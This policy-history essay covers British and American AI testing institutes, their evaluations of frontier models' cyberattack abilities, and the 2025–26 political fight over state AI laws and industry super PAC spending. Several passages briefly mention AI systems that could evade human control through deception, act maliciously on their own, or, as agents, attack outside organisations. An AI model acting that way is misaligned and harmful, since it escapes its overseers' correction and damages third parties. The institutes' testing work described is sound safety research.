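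Hogarth was more a well-informed go-between than a researcher, and he spent his first months recruiting researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, many of whom took a pay cut. Yoshua Bengio sat on his advisory board with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, so security officials were involved from the start.

In November 2023, when Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body. By 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's.

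AISI found it harder to get access to models than to hire staff. Leading companies had promised Sunak early access, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not let AISI test a model before release. Access improved that summer, when Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

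### An American duty to report

President Biden started by placing a legal duty on AI developers. His executive order of October 2023 covered jobs, privacy and civil rights as well as security, but he based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and gave its purpose as keeping reliable AI available "for the national defense". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2023) applied the duty to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, so loss of control was part of an American national-security definition in 2023.

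Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the finished model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights against theft, and how the model had done in safety tests. The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

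The order gave officials information but left release decisions to developers, who did not have to pass a test or wait for permission. Even so, Republicans in Congress objected that Biden was stretching a wartime law to cover commercial software. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

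The testers worked in a separate body, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced during the Bletchley summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory that writes technical standards and has no power to regulate. Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had worked on AI policy in the White House, became director. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop a standard method for training chatbots from human feedback, led the technical work on safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to their models before and after release. That autumn the institute and AISI jointly tested models from both companies.

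Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave this small office a larger role, making it the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The office was to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, act maliciously on their own, or build other models that could do the same. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyber risks, and the Energy Department would run those for nuclear risks. Participation remained voluntary for the companies.

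### Two new names

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle said in his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*) that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but added that the country could not have the benefits of AI without mitigating its risks.

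The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the changes that accompanied the new name. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, beginning with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and more closely with the intelligence community. It would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change", and Hogarth, still the chair, said it had concentrated on security from the beginning.

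Most reporters interpreted the new name as a retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* connected the change with Britain's refusal that week to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes The Register's summary, "Enjoy your biased, racist AI". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted "safety" as having also covered misinformation and AI's effects on society. The OECD's entry, by contrast, says the new name reflected a broader mandate.

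The institute's own plans are better evidence. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, appeared in November 2023, and it published a full research agenda in May 2025, three months after the renaming.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, as "autonomous systems" |
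| Manipulation and persuasion | Included, under societal impacts | Included, as "human influence" |
| Biased outputs | Included, under societal impacts | Gone |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | No separate programme | A programme of its own |

Kyle was nearly right, since most of the programme survived, including parts that a security agency might have been expected to drop. The institute still lists a large study of how chatbots persuade people among its main work, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* still defines the institute's mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting these to security. The main loss was its work on bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for instance through a competition for ways to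 reduce discrimination. But such a competition doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models, so the move took the subject away from the people best placed to test for bias. The agendas show what the researchers planned but not how they divided their time or money, so effort could have shifted towards crime and weapons without the agendas showing it.

Of the earlier safety concerns, loss of control most clearly survived the shift to "security". In his letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and he cited the international scientific report that Bengio led. In late November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, but was not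 certain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the mission he gave the new centre was almost entirely about national security. CAISI would test for "demonstrable" risks, and he gave cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples. His examples did not include malicious behaviour by models themselves, which Biden's memorandum had listed. CAISI would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, compare those models with American ones, and argue abroad against rules that Washington considered burdensome.

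Lutnick had kept misuse as a concern and added the race with China. One of CAISI's first big reports, in September 2025, examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American models in performance and security, and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. Both findings may be correct, but an office whose job includes promoting American AI will have trouble persuading foreigners that it judges American and Chinese models by the same standard. By November 2026 the Associated Press was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name probably follows from an order, described in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, in which Trump told agencies to call the same technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

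### From a question to a finding

A capability evaluation tests a narrow question about what a model can do, usually something harmful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release. A company may have good reasons to say this, but it also makes the company's product look good. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AISI received early access and tested whether Mythos was a large step up from earlier models. It had given models the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare their results directly.

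Next the testers need tasks that stand in for the real danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In capture-the-flag puzzles, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so the testers also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Capturing it completely takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert 20 hours.

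They then decide how much help to give the model. If they give it poor tools or stop it early, it will look safer than it is. AISI told Mythos what to do, gave it access to the simulated network and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Mythos was still improving at that limit, so its score is better read as a minimum.

The testers run each model repeatedly because it can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 across the seven that failed. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into that failure, because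 the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers, not on the industrial part.

The model finished three times in only ten attempts, so its true success rate could, statistically, plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result is still useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

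On a real network those attempts might not be independent, because a clumsy first one could alert the defenders. AISI's ranges had no defenders and lacked some common security tools, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks by itself once somebody had given it access, but said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. It therefore advised organisations to take basic precautions: install updates, control who has access and keep logs.

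The test also doesn't show what Mythos would do unasked, because AISI had instructed it to attack. A finding about capability supports concern about misuse, but loss of control depends on how a model behaves when its instructions don't ask for harm, which takes a different experiment. A cyber range also can't show how many criminals would obtain the model or what they would want to do with it.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from the earlier version's three successes on "The Last Ones" to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. Finishing "Cooling Tower"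 is better evidence, since no model had done it before.

AISI has also had trouble estimating how quickly models' cyber abilities are improving. It measures the length of cyber tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and that AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

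As a result, the tests quickly become too easy. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its newest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, staff had planned to use the test for several months. Once every strong model passes a test, the results no longer distinguish between them, and someone has to build a harder test before officials can learn anything from the next release.

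### How safe is safe enough?

Before Mythos was tested, nobody in the British government had said what score out of ten would make a model too dangerous to release. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) consider the lack of such a threshold the main failing of the whole approach. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and they take their standard from older fields of engineering. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, which engineers can use to calculate whether a reactor is acceptable.

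Starr distinguished a society's risk tolerance, how much danger its members will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate the danger. Dahl drew a similar distinction between judging a danger and deciding how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race with China has let AI companies, and the safety organisations around them, do both. Developers write their own thresholds, often using words such as "catastrophe" that nobody has quantified, while urgency becomes a reason to use unreliable systems in the armed forces. Company secrecy and military classification make the results hard to check.

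They mainly criticize AI companies and military users. They mention the British institute once, as a government body that evaluates general capabilities instead of checking whether a system is fit for a particular purpose. They contrast this with aviation, where inspectors approve a particular design against requirements for its intended use. The argument is strong for software that helps choose bombing targets. It applies less well to AISI's work, because criminals put general-purpose models to uses of their own choosing, and a test of the maker's intended use would miss those uses.

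The renaming also cannot have lowered AISI's risk threshold, because AISI did not have one. The criticism still holds in a weaker form. When ministers describe testing as a service to national security, they can pass a worrying result to the right agencies and tell businesses to update their software without having to say publicly how much risk is too much.

The practical reply to the critics is that a security label kept the institutes open. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its passages on discrimination and workers' rights, but his administration kept the American institute under a new name. In Britain, funding closely followed the security argument. The October 2026 budget gave AISI another £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the chancellor, John Healey, calling national security a government's first duty. He also set aside £40 million for a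 unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. Security ties can also help the institutes gain access to companies. Government specialists know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company cannot easily learn elsewhere, so the company has a reason to let them in.

The "security" label probably explains the survival of the American testers better than it explains the size of either country's budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* places the new British money after months of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, which would have encouraged more spending under any name. The American centre has the same kind of security mission but receives only about $10 million a year.

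### What the testers can demand

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has no such legal power, that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and that its access has been threatened. The government had intended to change this. In a statement on the UK Parliament website shortly before the renaming, ministers repeated an election promise to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models and to strengthen AISI's role. They had not done so by December 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and it planned to examine how companies might report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

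This dependence affects how freely the testers can speak. If AISI embarrasses a company, it may not see that company's next model, but if it never embarrasses one, the public has less reason to trust it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Its position inside government became delicate too in July 2026, when Burnham broke up its parent department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, next to the prime minister's own staff. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also gives the Cabinet Office the job of spreading AI through the civil service, so the officials in charge of the testers now want the technology to succeed.

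American testers lost their only source of compulsory information when Trump revoked Biden's order. In September 2026, three months after Trump signed his own executive order on frontier AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that the companies' commitments were "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for mandatory independent audits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for something similar on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wanted Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt work on a model that nobody could easily contain. California has more legal power over these companies than either national institute, since it can at least fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

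The testers cannot delay a release either. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, but the results became public about two weeks after customers started using the model. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the released one had stricter safeguards against cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's official authority on cybersecurity, confirmed that the tested models lacked the public version's safeguards, but still told organisations to disconnect any system that did not need to be online.

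## Investors in office and in elections: the fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

Neither national testing institute could compel a company to do anything, so the few binding American rules on frontier AI came from the states. California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, and Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024. The Trump administration, some members of Congress and a group of wealthy technology investors wanted federal law to override such rules, a step called preemption. They argued that fifty sets of state rules would help China win.

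### An investor in the White House

David Sacks led the effort inside the government. Trump chose him as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks had been a senior executive at PayPal, founded a workplace-messaging company that Microsoft bought, and then co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile, lists the defence company Anduril and the AI coding start-up Replit among the firm's investments. He had contributory expertise in building and financing software companies, but had not worked in AI research or national security.

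Though called a "czar," Sacks was formally a special government employee, a category meant for outside experts who advise the government temporarily. He took no salary, could keep his job at Craft, and could work for the government at most 130 days a year.

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government waives the rule. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025. The Lever published part of the first, in which White House counsel David Warrington excused any conflict of interest over rules that applied to the digital-asset industry in general. The second covered AI. According to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), the waivers stated that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

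The newspaper counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. The count is a poor measure of how much money was at stake, since some holdings may have been tiny and nearly every software company now claims a connection to AI. His public filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes. His spokeswoman replied that the conflict-of-interest story was false. She said he had followed the ethics office's advice about which investments to sell, and that the job had cost him money.

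Few people could check this. Warrington worked for Trump, who had appointed Sacks. Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver, and by May its acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren asked Greer to explain the crypto waiver. In September she and other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked, in a letter posted on her office's website. As members of the minority party, they had no power to subpoena the answers.

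Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who had once worked for the investor Peter Thiel. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out some federal money. Sacks also supported scrapping Biden's worldwide limits on AI chip exports, and he defended selling certain Nvidia chips to China. He argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it become a serious competitor. Many members of Congress who also wanted to beat China thought the sales would help it catch up.

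Sacks thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models had similar abilities and no company had pulled ahead by having its AI improve itself. He was right that the leading companies remained close, but he was mostly answering the prediction that a single company would suddenly take off. AI agents could still cause trouble without that happening, as they did the next summer when they attacked outside organisations.

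### Ten years without state laws

The first attempt at preemption was in a budget bill. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without putting a federal rule in their place. Some members had missed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill had she known about it.

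Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, defended the moratorium in the Senate, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern money, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband funds.

Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the clause in May, and in June seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Republican leaders to remove it. They said states had already passed laws to protect children and consumers and should not lose those laws when Congress had no replacement. Their argument did not require disputing any claims about China, and most of the laws they defended had little to do with how fast anyone could train a frontier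 model.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt such laws and child-safety laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would let companies challenge the laws that the exemptions were supposed to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the moratorium altogether.

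The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Fewer senators opposed preemption than the count suggests. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose, and so did other senators who later supported a federal standard. But the vote shows that few senators were willing to defend a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.

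The Brennan Center notes that Sam Altman gave Cruz and Blackburn $3,300 each, then the legal maximum, in October 2024. The two senators ended up on opposite sides, so the donations don't explain much, and larger sums came later.

### Preemption by order

In November, Republican leaders in the House considered attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump supported a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise "easily catch" the United States. The leaders dropped the idea in early December because they lacked the votes.

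Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and state laws as an obstacle to winning it. A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump used the powers he had:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, for example on the ground that their laws interfered with interstate commerce.
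2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their money from a $42 billion broadband programme.
3. Two independent agencies were to consider federal rules or policies that might override state ones.
4. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a law for Congress, leaving alone state rules on child safety and a few other subjects.

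The order's example of a bad state law was Colorado's. The White House objected that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. That objection has no obvious connection to China, and the law did not deal with misuse or loss of control in frontier models. Trump had used an argument about national survival to attack a much wider set of laws.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, responded that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, and Gavin Newsom accused Trump and Sacks of running a con. Later that month, Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed the RAISE Act, her state's law on frontier models. The threat of lawsuits and lost broadband funding could still discourage states with less money for lawyers or a greater need for broadband, even if the federal government never won a case.

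On 20 March 2026 the White House published the framework that Sacks and Kratsios had prepared. They asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI, and in particular to stop states from regulating how companies develop it. They argued that AI development crosses state borders and has implications for foreign policy and national security. OpenAI had made a similar argument against SB 1047. Under the framework, states would have kept their general laws on fraud and child protection and their control over where companies build data centres. Sacks and Kratsios also opposed a new federal regulator. Their proposal would therefore have removed the states' say over frontier models on security grounds without giving any federal agency the duty to approve or reject those models.

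Sacks announced within days that he was no longer a special government employee. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which only advises the president, and later helped delay the order on testing that Trump signed in June. According to The Verge's *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar*, his attempts to ban state laws had alienated Republican governors and Trump's populist supporters and made some of his other policies politically toxic.

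### Two networks of donors

The investors who wanted preemption had also begun to spend on elections, mainly through super PACs. These are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but many work alongside non-profit groups that don't have to.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched a network called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with $100 million and would share Sacks's stance on regulation. It paid for advertisements through two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its non-profit, Build American AI, pressed for federal instead of state rules. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker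 Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the non-profit urged Congress to adopt the White House framework.

A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. It is run by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Much of its money comes from Anthropic and Anthropic employees.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic, through a non-profit; Dario Amodei ($1 million) and other Anthropic staff |
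| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent for or against federal candidates, from election filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Total spent on the midterms, as reported in the press | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |

The filing totals come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its companion page on Public First, and the totals in the last row come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The filings cover only money spent directly on urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. The larger totals in the last row probably also include running costs, state races, grants to other groups and general advertising about AI. Outsiders can check the filing totals line by line, but the larger total for Public First is the group's own figure.

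The same caution applies to fundraising. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to its non-profit. The committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March lists a single donation, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to the firm's two founders. Its only other income was bank interest.

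Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs while asking AI companies to be more open. By summer Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its donations must not pay for election campaigns, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. This restriction matters less than it sounds, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and free up other donors' money for elections.

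The donors differ in what they know. Several of Public First's named donors are researchers, such as Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, whereas most of the money behind Leading the Future came from two investors and a company president. But Anthropic's employees also have a stake in their company, and critics say the rules it supports would suit its business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political donations at over $180 million, a total that includes donors on opposing sides.

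In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in May, the same group accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding how they spent their money by paying through shell companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that more than $30 million went through newly created Delaware corporations. If the accusation is right, the official filings don't show who did the work.

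### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly and a former Palantir employee, wrote the RAISE Act. In late 2025 he entered the race for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and the Leading the Future network made him its first target. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, the network's leaders said his legislation would handcuff "the entire country’s ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation". Think Big, which is part of the network, spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all of the network's spending against federal candidates.

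Public First spent much more to support Bores. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the support from one of its super PACs at $15 million, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all the pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who got 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

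Leading the Future could say that its target had lost, and other legislators may have taken this as a warning. But the side with about twice as much money lost, so money alone did not decide the result. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the voters chose one supporter of the law over another. With several well-known candidates in the race, including a grandson of President Kennedy, nobody can tell how many votes the advertisements moved.

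Deterrence is harder to measure, because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced. Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act shortly after the first advertisements appeared, and the version she approved was weaker. But companies had already been lobbying her for months, so the timing doesn't show that the advertisements influenced her.

The winners also lost support over their victory. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

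### What the advertisements said

Advertisements from AI groups usually avoided mentioning AI, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*, so voters seldom heard the donors' case. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found contradictory messages for the two parties. Leading the Future's Democratic committee praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while voters in Texas heard that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior".

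The donors argued to politicians and journalists that state laws threatened national security, but promoted their candidates to voters on other grounds. In the terms of securitization theory, the public was not the audience for the security argument, so a vote for one of those candidates can't count as acceptance of it.

### The November results

By the general election both networks had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had mostly supported candidates in safe seats and those it had already helped in primaries.

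This makes its success rate hard to interpret. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the group's 48 congressional candidates, or 85%, with two races still undecided. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, whom the group backed, later lost one of those two. Public First won 10 of 17, or 59%. A group that backs an incumbent in a safe district will usually see that candidate win, however much it spends. The spending hasn't changed who sits in Congress, but it may gain the incumbent's goodwill, which could be the purpose.

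Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. The network spent about $5 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost to a Democrat. Its candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost. Public First welcomed the election of two candidates who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

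The results support less than the victory statements claim. Democrats did well across the country and took the House, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of AI investors' money. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Republicans backed by Public First also lost in several places. Separating the effect of AI policy from the national swing would require comparing similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI, and the victory statements include no such comparison.

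Some winning candidates also disappointed their sponsors. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. McAdams wanted "federal guardrails".

*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". She had no obvious reason to flatter the other side, but this was her impression of the campaign, and voters were also angry about jobs and about how much electricity data centres use.

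Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That rule lets a minority block a federal safety law, but it also makes the law his own network wanted hard to pass. As long as Congress does nothing, the state laws remain in force.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls measure opinion on AI rules more directly than elections do, though their results depend a good deal on wording. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private successor to Schmidt's commission, surveyed 3,128 adults. Given a choice close to the one in the race argument, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even with fewer such rules. Large majorities of both parties chose the rules.

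Some people might have answered differently if the question had included the possibility that China might get ahead. The question also did not specify whether states or the federal government should write the rules, so supporters of a strict federal standard and supporters of California's law would have given the same answer.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these, 58% chose not far enough and 21% chose too far. Pew asked the same question of about a thousand American AI experts, mostly conference presenters in the field, and 56% chose not far enough. The similar result among experts suggests that the public doesn't want rules only because it misunderstands the technology.

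In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. In the same month's exit polling, 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That question combined AI with data centres, and people who object to a data centre near their home, as 70% did in a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, may be thinking of noise, water and electricity bills. Fortune reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres, but those votes are very weak evidence of whether voters want a government to test frontier models.

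### Should investors advise on AI?

Investors know things officials need to know. A venture capitalist talks to dozens of start-ups a month and can tell a minister which products work, what a reporting duty would cost a ten-person company and where the next competitor is likely to come from. A scientist at a large company sees one laboratory in more detail but may not know, or may not want to say, how a rule would hurt the company's smaller rivals. Investors are also used to deciding quickly on incomplete information. Sacks and his colleagues produced a national plan within six months of Trump's inauguration, less time than Schumer's forums took to produce a list of suggestions.

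The part-time post also has a sensible purpose, because the government would lose many people who know a fast-moving industry from the inside if it required every adviser to sell all their investments. Defenders of Sacks could add that his views were public before Trump appointed him, and that voters had elected a president who promised to deregulate.

The obvious objection is that an adviser with hundreds of technology investments will often gain from lighter regulation, even when no single company's fate depends on his advice. Selling the stakes helps, but it can't remove his friendships in the industry or his expectation of returning to it. Britain made Ian Hogarth sell his stakes in model developers, which suggests that a government can demand more than Sacks's waivers required and still find someone qualified.

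A less familiar objection is that instincts about risk learned from investing could mislead a government, even if the adviser is honest. If a start-up fails, its backers lose only the money they put in, while one great success can pay for many failures. A longtime investor therefore has good reason to fear missing an opportunity more than backing a bad one. But the losses from a cyberattack or an epidemic have no such limit, and they fall mostly on people who never invested.

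Their political experience is also narrow. Sacks understood software markets, but he misjudged how Republican governors would react when Washington tried to take away their powers. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman paid for a campaign that made Bores famous and upset OpenAI's staff.

Sacks helped set the policy, drafted the proposed law and spoke for the president on it, while the White House alone decided whether his investments mattered. A government can ask investors what a rule would cost without giving them such a large role.

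## Anthropic against the Department of War: may a company limit military use?

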